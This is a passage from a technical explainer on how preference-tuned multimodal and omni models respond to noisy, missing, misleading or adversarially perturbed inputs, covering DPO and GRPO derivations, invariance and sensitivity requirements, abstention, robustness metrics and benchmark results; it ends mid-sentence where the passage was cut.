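# Robustness of preference-tuned multimodal models to irrelevant and adversarial input corruption

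## What are multimodal models, preference tuning and input corruption?

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts other kinds of input as well as text. Each kind of input (text, image, video or audio) is called a modality, and an omni model takes text, audio and video together. People use these models to describe recordings, answer questions about them and hold spoken conversations. A question often needs only one of the inputs, but the model processes all of them. Robustness researchers study what happens to the answer when an input is noisy, missing, misleading or deliberately altered. They also study whether training can make the model base its answer on the input that contains the evidence.

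Suppose a model is given a video with barking on the soundtrack but no dog in the picture, and is asked "Is a dog visible?" The correct answer is no. The picture is the relevant modality because it holds the evidence, and the soundtrack is irrelevant because the question can be answered without it. Changing the soundtrack should not change the answer (invariance), but adding a dog to the picture should (sensitivity). A model that answers "yes" because of the barking shows a cross-modal hallucination, an error in which the answer describes something audible as visible, or the reverse.

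*AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tests for this error. It includes 1,136 questions about whether an object is visible in a video. In half of them, the object makes a sound but stays out of view, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. Models also make the reverse error. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scene that shows a blue car and a woman walking a dog, both silent, while an ambulance siren sounds off-screen. The model's description includes engine noise and barking but leaves out the siren.

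### How pictures and sound become tokens

A language model processes a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word, which the model represents as a vector, a long list of numbers. To add images or sound to this sequence, a separate network called an encoder splits the input into small pieces and computes a vector for each. A small network called an adapter or projector then converts these vectors to the format of the word vectors, so the language model can process them much like words.

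The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a much-studied omni model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each audio token covers about 40 milliseconds of sound, so a one-second bark takes about 25 tokens. The vision encoder divides a frame into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and merges them two by two, so one token covers 28 by 28 pixels. Audio tokens are coarser in the successor models, which the Qwen Team describes in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026). They cover about 80 milliseconds in the first and 160 in the second, which reduces the same bark to about six tokens. The sequences are still long. *OmniZip* (2025), a method for compressing them, puts the usual total for a video at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, compared with about five for the question about the dog.

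Qwen2.5-Omni arranges a video in two-second chunks, with the picture tokens of each chunk first and its sound tokens after them. The question follows at the end. The whole sequence then passes through dozens of layers, and in each layer every token updates its vector by attention, a weighted average over other tokens:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+M\right)V$$

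Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ (queries, keys and values) are learned projections of the token vectors, $d$ is the length of each query, and $M$ is the causal mask, which is $-\infty$ where a token would draw on a later one and 0 everywhere else. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so no permitted token gets a weight of exactly zero. The question and answer come after the barking, so every word in them can draw on it. The barking can also reach the answer through the picture, because picture tokens from the second chunk onwards draw on the sound tokens of earlier chunks. The architecture does not block the soundtrack even when the question is only about the picture.

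In *From Senses to Decisions*, Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this possible influence is real. They took multiple-choice questions that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly, set the mask to $-\infty$ between two groups of tokens in seven neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the answer fell. Information moved from the picture and sound tokens to the question tokens in the middle layers, and from the question tokens to the final position in the late layers. When the picture was enough to answer a question, most of the information came from the picture, so the model already selects among its inputs to some degree.

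The selection works less well when sound and picture disagree. Selvakumar and colleagues gave the same model videos with swapped soundtracks and asked it to describe what it saw and heard. Its captions scored only 23% for fidelity to the sound, compared with 60% for ordinary videos. Yet the words the researchers decoded from the internal vectors of the audio tokens scored 61.4%. The model had represented the sound internally, but the picture overrode it in the deeper layers.

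### Preference tuning, step by step

Developers first train a model to predict text and other data, and then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Preference tuning usually comes after that. Each item of preference data is a triple of an input $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). In the running example, $x$ is the picture, the soundtrack and the question together, $y_w$ is "No" and $y_l$ is "Yes". The model, with parameters $\theta$, gives a response $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the input and the tokens before it.

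Comparisons alone are not yet something to maximise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

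Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons. It then trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which tuning starts, and $\beta$ sets its price. Without the penalty the model could drift to outputs on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. The distance in it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

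$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Suppose the reference model puts 40% on "No" and 60% on "Yes" for the barking video, and the model in training now puts 70% on "No" and 30% on "Yes". The divergence of the second distribution from the first is $0.7\ln(0.7/0.4)+0.3\ln(0.3/0.6)=0.184$ nats. In the other direction it is 0.192 nats, so the order of the distributions matters.

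Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is dispensable. For any given reward, the objective above has a known best solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model takes the reference probabilities and scales each up or down according to its reward; $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to one input, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference of the rewards. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

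$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of triples. A model's log-ratio is its log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is $\beta$ times the amount by which the model's log-ratio exceeds the reference model's.

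For the barking video, the model's log-ratio is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.847$ and the reference model's is $\ln(0.4/0.6)=-0.405$, a difference of 1.253. *MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026), a preference-tuning method aimed at cross-modal hallucination, sets $\beta$ to 0.1. Multiplying the difference by this value gives 0.125, so the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.125)=0.632$. At the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical, the loss is $\ln 2=0.693$.

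The model's favoured answer has changed from wrong to right, but the loss has fallen by less than a tenth. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of one minus the $\sigma$ value. That weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.469. Reducing the loss to 0.1 would require a difference of about 22.5 nats, so DPO keeps increasing that difference long after the model answers correctly.

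The DPO loss compares two responses to the same input $x$, so it doesn't specify what should happen when the soundtrack changes. Chaubey and colleagues add terms that specify this.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces preference pairs with questions whose answers a program can check, such as sums or multiple-choice items. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same input, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers to the dog question are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation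 0.433, so each right answer scores +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, but limits the credit given to any single large change. A group in which all eight answers are right, or all wrong, provides no training signal.

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and can teach preferences for which no checker exists, such as a pleasant tone of voice. GRPO samples new responses from the model during training and, in this form, rewards only the final answer. A "No" that comes from the language prior (the answer the model would favour from the question text alone) therefore gets the same reward of 1 as a "No" that comes from the picture. Developers also combine the two approaches. To train the speech-generating part of Qwen3.5-Omni, the Qwen Team used DPO on human-annotated pairs, together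 with rule-based rewards and an algorithm called GSPO.

### Kinds of corruption

Corruption means any change to an input, whether accidental or deliberate. The table lists five kinds in order of severity, with the soundtrack of the barking video as the example.

| Kind | Example | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Hiss over the barking | No |
| Masking or blanking | Silence in place of some or all of the sound | No |
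| Replacement by unrelated content | Piano music from another clip | No |
| Misleading content | A voice claiming that a dog is standing by the gate | Not necessarily |
| Optimised perturbation | A faint signal that pushes the answer towards "Yes" | Yes |

Severity here means how directly the change pushes the model towards a wrong answer. It does not reliably indicate how much of the signal changes, because an optimised perturbation can be the smallest of the five in volume or brightness.

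Work on milder corruption goes back to Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), whose *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* tested image classifiers on everyday damage rather than worst-case perturbations. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) applies their scheme of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion to multimodal models. The strength of the corruption matters as much as its type. Chaubey and colleagues added noise to inputs in steps and found that the result still resembled the original after ten steps. Wang and colleagues observed that an image often stays recognisable even under heavy pixel noise, so they masked patches instead, 60% of them in their main illustration.

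Inputs corrupted by replacement still look normal. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) starts with items whose picture, sound and text all depict the same thing, then swaps in content from other items to produce every combination of replaced and intact inputs, eight in all. When two of the three inputs were replaced, human annotators judged that a model should decline to answer in at most 4% of cases, because the intact input was usually enough. When all three were replaced, they judged that it should decline in about 98% of cases.

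Whether a replacement is unrelated or misleading depends on the question. A barking soundtrack is unrelated to "Is a car visible?" but misleading for "Is a dog visible?" Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested the two separately. In image tasks, they preceded the question with either unrelated scientific facts or a false description that linked a wrong option to the image. In text tasks, they attached an unrelated photograph or a plain black or white canvas.

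The same researchers also trained models on optimised perturbations, which they define as

$$\delta=\underset{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}{\arg\max}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(Z+\delta)\big)$$

$Z$ stands for the token vectors, $f$ for the model and $\mathcal{L}$ for its loss on the correct answer; $\epsilon$ caps the change to any single number in the vectors. The search starts from random noise, moves repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims the change back to the cap after each move. A mask confines the changes to the irrelevant modality. Cai and colleagues change vectors inside the model. An attacker who can only upload a file cannot do this directly and has to find pixels or sound waves with a similar effect.

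The first three kinds can arise without anyone intending harm, for example from a poor microphone, a covered lens or a television in the next room. Misleading content can be accidental, such as a dog barking off-screen, or deliberate, if somebody planted the sound. An optimised perturbation exists only if someone deliberately searches for it, and random noise is a poor substitute for one in a test. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attack.

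Published tests cover this range unevenly. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) corrupts text, picture and sound, singly and jointly, at four levels of severity, and reports that earlier corruption benchmarks changed only one modality at a time. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that a substantial portion of the published work on deliberate attacks concerns models that take images and text, while audio and video appear less often.

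## How should an answer change when an input is corrupted?

How an answer should change when an input is corrupted depends on whether the correct answer has changed. The size of the corruption doesn't determine this, because a small change can remove all the evidence and a large one can leave it intact. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes this with a labelling oracle $\mathcal{O}$, an ideal judge who gives every input its true label, or $\bot$ if no label fits. In the paper's experiments, a group of people plays this role. The paper uses the oracle for image classifiers, but it also works for yes-or-no questions about a video, where the oracle answers "Yes", "No", or $\bot$ if the inputs are not enough to answer the question.

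### Two requirements and six cases

Let $q$ be the question, $r$ the relevant input and $u$ the irrelevant one, and let a prime mark a corrupted version. The two requirements are:

$$\text{Invariance:}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r,u,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r,u',q)\big)\le\epsilon$$

$$\text{Sensitivity:}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r,u,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r',u,q)\big)\ge m\quad\text{if }\mathcal{O}(r',u,q)\ne\mathcal{O}(r,u,q)$$

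The tester chooses the small tolerance $\epsilon$ and the margin $m$. Chaubey and colleagues state the same pair in words and add that the output should shift "appropriately" when the relevant input is corrupted. The formula does not capture this requirement, because KL divergence measures how far a distribution moves but not whether it moves towards the right answer.

Suppose a tester replaces the barking in the running example with silence, and one model's probability of answering "Yes" to "Is a dog visible?" moves from 0.10 to 0.12. The divergence is $0.10\ln(0.10/0.12)+0.90\ln(0.90/0.88)=0.002$ nats. Another model moves from 0.70 to 0.10, which gives $0.70\ln(0.70/0.10)+0.30\ln(0.30/0.90)=1.03$ nats, about 500 times as much. The barking caused the second model's "Yes", so silence corrected its answer, but the large shift still shows that the model is not invariant to the audio.

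The table shows what the model should do in each case. In the bottom row, "evidence" means evidence about what is audible, although this question is about something else.

| Corrupted input | Evidence preserved | Evidence altered | Evidence destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture (relevant) | Light grain on the frames: keep "No" | A dog edited into the yard: change to "Yes" | Black frames: express uncertainty or decline to answer |
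| Soundtrack (irrelevant) | Faint hiss over the barking: keep "No" | Meowing instead of barking: keep "No" | Silence: keep "No" |

A model needs to be both invariant and sensitive. One that answers "No" to everything is perfectly invariant, with a divergence of zero under every corruption, but it misses every dog. Sensitivity alone also fails, because if the answer changes with every altered pixel, light grain is enough to make the model report a dog that isn't there.

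A model can ignore irrelevant input and respond to relevant input, yet still answer incorrectly. It could answer "Yes" for every yard without a dog and "No" for every yard with one. It would ignore the soundtrack and respond to the picture, but it would always be wrong. A test therefore also has to measure accuracy on the uncorrupted input.

### When the evidence is gone

If the frames are black, the oracle returns $\bot$. A model that can answer freely should say that it cannot see the scene. If it has to choose between "Yes" and "No", its probabilities should be roughly what they would be without a picture, for example 0.5 each if half of all such videos show a dog.

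Divergence alone rewards the wrong behaviour here. If the probability of "Yes" rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If it rises to 0.95, the model in effect reports a dog on a black screen, but the divergence is 2.38 nats, which counts as much greater sensitivity.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, test abstention directly with 1,404 matched pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. One item in each pair has a definite answer. In the other, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question itself has no answer. Their score is

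$$\text{PECS}=\text{accuracy}\times\max(0,\ \text{correct abstentions}-\text{false abstentions})$$

Accuracy and false abstentions are shares of the answerable items, and correct abstentions are a share of the unanswerable items. A model that never abstains scores zero, and so does a model that always abstains, because its two abstention rates cancel.

Under an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of 16 models, at 0.292. It answered 63% of the answerable items correctly and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones. When the prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the highest score was 0.568, achieved by a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The low scores under the ordinary prompt therefore partly reflect the models' default behavior, not only what they can detect.

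Whether a model abstains also depends on the type of damage and the type of question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that models abstain when an image or text is absent, but try to reconcile evidence that is degraded or contradictory. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three models answered every question after the testers removed the images. Gemma 4 31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting.

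Some models also describe pictures that they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models of the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 generation about missing images. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average.

### Robust classifiers that miss real changes

A demand for stability can go too far within a single input. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example near an image $x$ that a classifier labels correctly:

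- In a sensitivity-based example, a small change leaves the true label alone but changes the classifier's label.
- In an invariance-based example, a small change gives the image a new true label, but the classifier keeps the old one.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples. Most defences address only sensitivity-based examples, by training the classifier to keep the same label under every change smaller than a budget $\epsilon$, such as a maximum change to any one pixel.

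The difficulty is that such distances do not track meaning. Let $y$ be the true label of $x$. The smallest change that gives the image a different true label has size

$$\epsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\|:\mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

Some harmless changes are larger than $\epsilon^*$. Shifting a digit slightly, for example, changes many pixels but not which digit it is. A classifier trained with a budget of at most $\epsilon^*$ may still fail on these changes, but a larger budget forces it to keep the old label on an image whose correct label has changed.

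Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance measure good enough to solve the problem is as hard as solving the classification task, because if a distance matched the oracle, giving each image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour would classify every image correctly.

They demonstrated the trade-off on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits and the only one on which researchers had then achieved strong robustness of this kind. For each test digit, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used the difference between the two images to alter the test image. In one example, changing a few clusters of pixels turns an 8 into a 3.

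Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When the program minimised the number of changed pixels, it succeeded on 55 of 100 images, changing about 26 pixels on average. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 37 of 100. One of the researchers edited digits by hand under the same limit and succeeded in 88% of cases.

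The team then tested classifiers on the images that people now saw as a different digit. On those with few altered pixels, an undefended network agreed with the human labels 80% of the time, while five networks built to resist adversarial perturbations agreed only 27% to 58% of the time. Training against larger perturbations reduced agreement.

One defence had a proof of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images the program made within this limit, the defended network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the true label never changes within the limit.

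MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so few images in the ordinary test set would expose the error. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the training images, the robust networks agreed with people more often, but still less often than the undefended network.

The trade-off between invariance and sensitivity is weaker when they apply to different modalities. In the digit experiments, both applied to the same image. For "Is a dog visible?", the answer should be invariant to the soundtrack and sensitive to the picture, so a model that ignored the sound would fully meet both requirements. But if the model learns to ignore sound in general, it will fail on "Is a dog audible?"

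Within the image, too, a model that ignores small changes may miss ones that matter. Adding a distant dog to a photograph of a field may change the signal less than harmless grain does, because the dog covers so few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example, in which replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image as much, by a standard measure, as adding barely visible random noise.

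The result about distances also applies to multimodal tests, so a tester cannot tell from the size of a corruption whether the evidence survived. Either people have to check the corrupted clips, or the tester has to construct them so that the correct answer is known.

### When the "irrelevant" input is evidence

In the running example, the soundtrack is irrelevant because the picture clearly shows an empty yard. Suppose instead that the video was shot at dusk, and a dark shape by the fence could be a dog or a sack. A bark would then make "Yes" more likely to be correct, and a model that uses it would be reasoning correctly.

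Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, give a formula for combining a text passage with an image. With sound in place of the text, it becomes

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\pi_0+\beta_a e_a+\beta_v e_v$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the log-odds of "Yes" given the question alone. The evidence from the sound, $e_a$, is the logarithm of how many times more likely that sound is when a dog is visible than when none is, and $e_v$ is the same quantity for the picture. For a calibrated observer, the weights $\beta_a$ and $\beta_v$ both equal 1.

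Suppose the prior odds are even and a bark is three times as likely when a dog is in view, so that $e_a=\ln 3=1.10$. If the clear picture alone puts the probability of "Yes" at 0.01, the bark raises it to 0.03. If the dusk picture alone puts it at 0.50, the bark raises it to 0.75. If the bark is then replaced with silence, which we treat as no evidence either way, the calibrated observer's answer shifts by 0.013 nats for the clear picture and 0.131 nats for the dusk picture. A strict invariance test would penalise the larger shift even though it is correct.

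Suppose a model sees an unclear shape by a fence and hears a bark. The bark should affect its answer about the shape only if the two plausibly have the same source. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007) studied this judgement in people in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*. Nineteen participants saw a brief flash and heard a brief tone, each from one of five positions, and reported where each came from. They perceived the tone as closer to the flash than it was, but this effect weakened as the distance between the two increased. A model that estimated whether the flash and tone shared a cause fitted the responses better than models that always combined the two signals or always treated them separately.

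People also rely more on sound when they see less. In *Semantic and spatial congruency mould audiovisual integration depending on perceptual awareness*, participants identified pictures while hearing matching or mismatched sounds. A matching sound raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.63 when the picture was visible and by 1.83 when participants could not consciously see it.

Multimodal models show some of the same behaviour. Barua and colleagues gave four open models 2,765 questions for which a text passage and an image supported different answers. As they blurred the images and replaced random words in the passages, the models' preferences moved gradually towards the more reliable source. They fitted the formula's weights on cases with at most one corrupted input, then predicted preferences when both were corrupted. The predictions explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three models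 and 69% for Gemma 3. These predictions were more accurate than those from a rule that follows whichever input gives the more confident answer.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) reports that many models gave a noisy image less weight when they estimated the ratio of two line lengths. However, the fitted weights sometimes differed from those of a calibrated observer. GPT-5 Mini was accurate overall even though it combined text and image inefficiently.

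Strict invariance is fair to require only when the relevant input is enough to answer the question. Chaubey and colleagues weight invariance less heavily than sensitivity in training because another input can still provide evidence, as when a bark confirms that a dog is present.

### What each measure records

Cai and colleagues define a changed answer causally. The tester intervenes on one input, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the most probable answer is different. Averaged over $N$ questions, this gives the flip rate:

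$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i\ne a_i'],\qquad a_i'=\arg\max_y\ \pi_\theta\big(y\mid r_i,\mathrm{do}(u_i=u_i'),q_i\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer before the intervention, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Judea Pearl's "do" notation marks a value that the experimenter sets. Comparing naturally noisy videos with clean ones would not isolate the effect of noise, because the noisy videos may also be darker or show busier scenes.

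The table applies several measures to four hypothetical models, before and after silence replaces the barking. The correct answer is "No" throughout. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. For a yes/no question, this equals the absolute change in the probability of "Yes".

| P(yes), before → after | Answer | KL (nats) | Total variation | Change in log-probability of "No" |
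|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 → 0.12 | No → No | 0.002 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.70 → 0.10 | Yes → No | 1.03 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| 0.48 → 0.52 | No → Yes | 0.003 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| 0.05 → 0.45 | No → No | 0.41 | 0.40 | −0.55 |

**Accuracy drop.** Three of the four answers are correct before the corruption and three are correct after it, so accuracy does not drop, although half the answers changed. The same thing happened when Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, added five seconds of silence to written arithmetic problems. The accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni stayed at 79.15%, while about 10% of its answers switched between right and wrong.

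Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, explain why such changes can cancel out. They studied language models compressed to save memory, and found that answers changed most often when the top two options had similar probabilities. Wrong answers tend to have these narrow margins. In one compressed 70-billion-parameter model, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed but only 5.0% of the right ones. There were fewer wrong answers before compression, so the model gained and lost similar numbers of right answers.

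**Flip rate** detects changes that cancel out in the accuracy figure, but it depends on a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, it counts a move from 0.48 to 0.52 but misses one from 0.05 to 0.45. Published definitions also differ in which changes they count. Li and colleagues' "influence rate" and Dutta and colleagues' "flips" include only changes between right and wrong answers, not changes from one wrong answer to another. Including changes between wrong answers would have raised Dutta and colleagues' figures on multiple-choice tests by another 20% to 40%.

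**KL divergence** detects shifts in a model's output probabilities that leave the answer unchanged, but it does not measure whether the answer is correct and is hard to convert into a number of changed answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. On any one dataset, the share of answers that changed grew roughly as the square root of KL, so four times the KL meant about twice as many changed answers. A small disturbance shifts the gap between the two leading options in proportion to its size, while KL grows with the square of that size.

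The conversion factor varied about fourfold across models and datasets, so the average KL on one test is a poor guide to flips on another. The factor for total variation was more stable, with a median of 1.05 flips per unit. These figures are for changes to a model's weights, and the ratio may differ for corrupted inputs.

The **shift in the correct answer's log-probability** shows whether corruption makes that answer more or less likely. For a visual question, the log-probability should fall sharply when the picture is corrupted and barely change when the soundtrack is corrupted. Chaubey and colleagues use these shifts to check their trained model. The measure does not show which other answers gained probability, so in a multiple-choice test it cannot distinguish a model that has become uncertain from one that has become confident in a particular wrong answer.

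### Controls for a fair test

Removing a barking soundtrack from a clip takes away both the barking and the audio input itself. Silence takes away only the barking. In Qwen2.5-Omni, five seconds of silence still add about 125 audio tokens to the sequence. A tester can separate the two effects with three versions of each clip: one with the original sound, one with silence and one with no soundtrack. Comparing the first two shows the effect of the barking, and comparing the last two shows the effect of having a soundtrack at all. The silence has to be as long as the original sound, because Li and colleagues found that longer silences disturbed answers more.

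A control test that removes the relevant input shows whether a question needs it. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of that is luck, since a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would keep 31% of it by guessing at random. The control should use the same prompt as the main test, because GPT-5.1 did worse when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess.

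*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows how much guessing can distort a control that removes the image. For 46% of 4,751 image questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, but many of those answers could be lucky guesses. The share was 61% for multiple-choice questions and 86% for yes/no questions, while five random guessers would reach 70% and 97%. It was 17.5% for the other open-ended questions, which give the clearest evidence because guessing rarely works on them.

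Answers can also change without any corruption, because many models sample their words at random. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared how often closed models changed their answers when the options were reordered and when the identical question was repeated. The two rates were about the same for every model except GPT-6 Luna. A flip rate should therefore be compared with a baseline from repeated runs on the same input, or measured with the model set to always choose its most probable next word.

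The corruption must also remove the evidence that the question depends on. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open image model, on true statements that an object was present. The average log-probability per token that the model gave these statements fell by 1.6 when the image was removed and by 1.4 when only the object was masked, so most of the effect came from the object itself. For statements that one object is to the left of another, a blank image was uninformative because it made "left" and "right" equally likely. Mirroring the image worked better because it lowered the score of the correct statement and raised that of the reversed one.

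A model trained on corrupted inputs may learn to recognise those particular corruptions. Black frames, for example, are easy to detect and rare in ordinary use. Cai and colleagues also tested their trained models with two corruptions absent from training: scraps of text from scanned forms in image tasks, and unrelated screenshots of mobile apps in text tasks.

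## How often do irrelevant images, sounds and text change a model's answer?

In most tests, harmless filler such as unrelated facts, silence or a random photograph changes fewer than half of a model's answers, while misleading text can change most of them. Nearly all the models tested are open models released between 2023 and 2025, and most have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results are therefore better evidence of what makes a model vulnerable than of how often today's strongest models fail.

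### Text added to an image question

Cai and colleagues tested 15 models on two collections of object photographs, Mini-ImageNet (2,000 test images) and Caltech-101 (1,020). They turned each photograph into a multiple-choice question and put their unrelated facts or false descriptions before it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Mini-ImageNet and, in its last three columns, for the reverse case, in which the researchers attached an irrelevant image to each of 1,000 written science questions from OpenBookQA.

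| Model (year) | Picture question alone | With unrelated facts | With misleading text | Science question with random pixels | With black image | With unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B (2023) | 92.0 | 87.1 | 13.6 | 50.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
| InstructBLIP-13B (2023) | 93.0 | 81.6 | 50.9 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 39.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 95.3 | 93.4 | 43.5 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 56.4 |
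| LLaVA-1.5-13B (2023) | 95.6 | 94.1 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B (2024) | 93.4 | 90.0 | 28.5 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B (2024) | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 87.7 | 88.4 | 85.7 |
| LLaVA-Next-72B (2024) | 97.7 | 97.8 | 83.0 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 86.2 |
| LLaVA-Next-110B (2024) | 98.4 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 89.2 |
| InternVL2-2B (2024) | 91.9 | 88.6 | 25.5 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 36.2 |
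| Qwen2-VL-2B (2024) | 98.7 | 98.6 | 75.8 | 59.6 | 63.4 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 99.0 | 99.1 | 96.3 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) | 98.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 99.3 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (2025) | 99.6 | 99.1 | 96.4 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 99.3 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 85.7 |

On the picture questions, the median loss was 0.5 percentage points with unrelated facts and 14.7 points with misleading text. The loss from misleading text ranged from 2.1 points for Qwen3-VL-8B to 78.4 for InstructBLIP-7B. The pattern was similar on Caltech-101.

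Cai and colleagues publish accuracies and not flip rates, but the accuracies still put limits on the flip rate. If accuracy is $A$ without the added text and $A'$ with it, then

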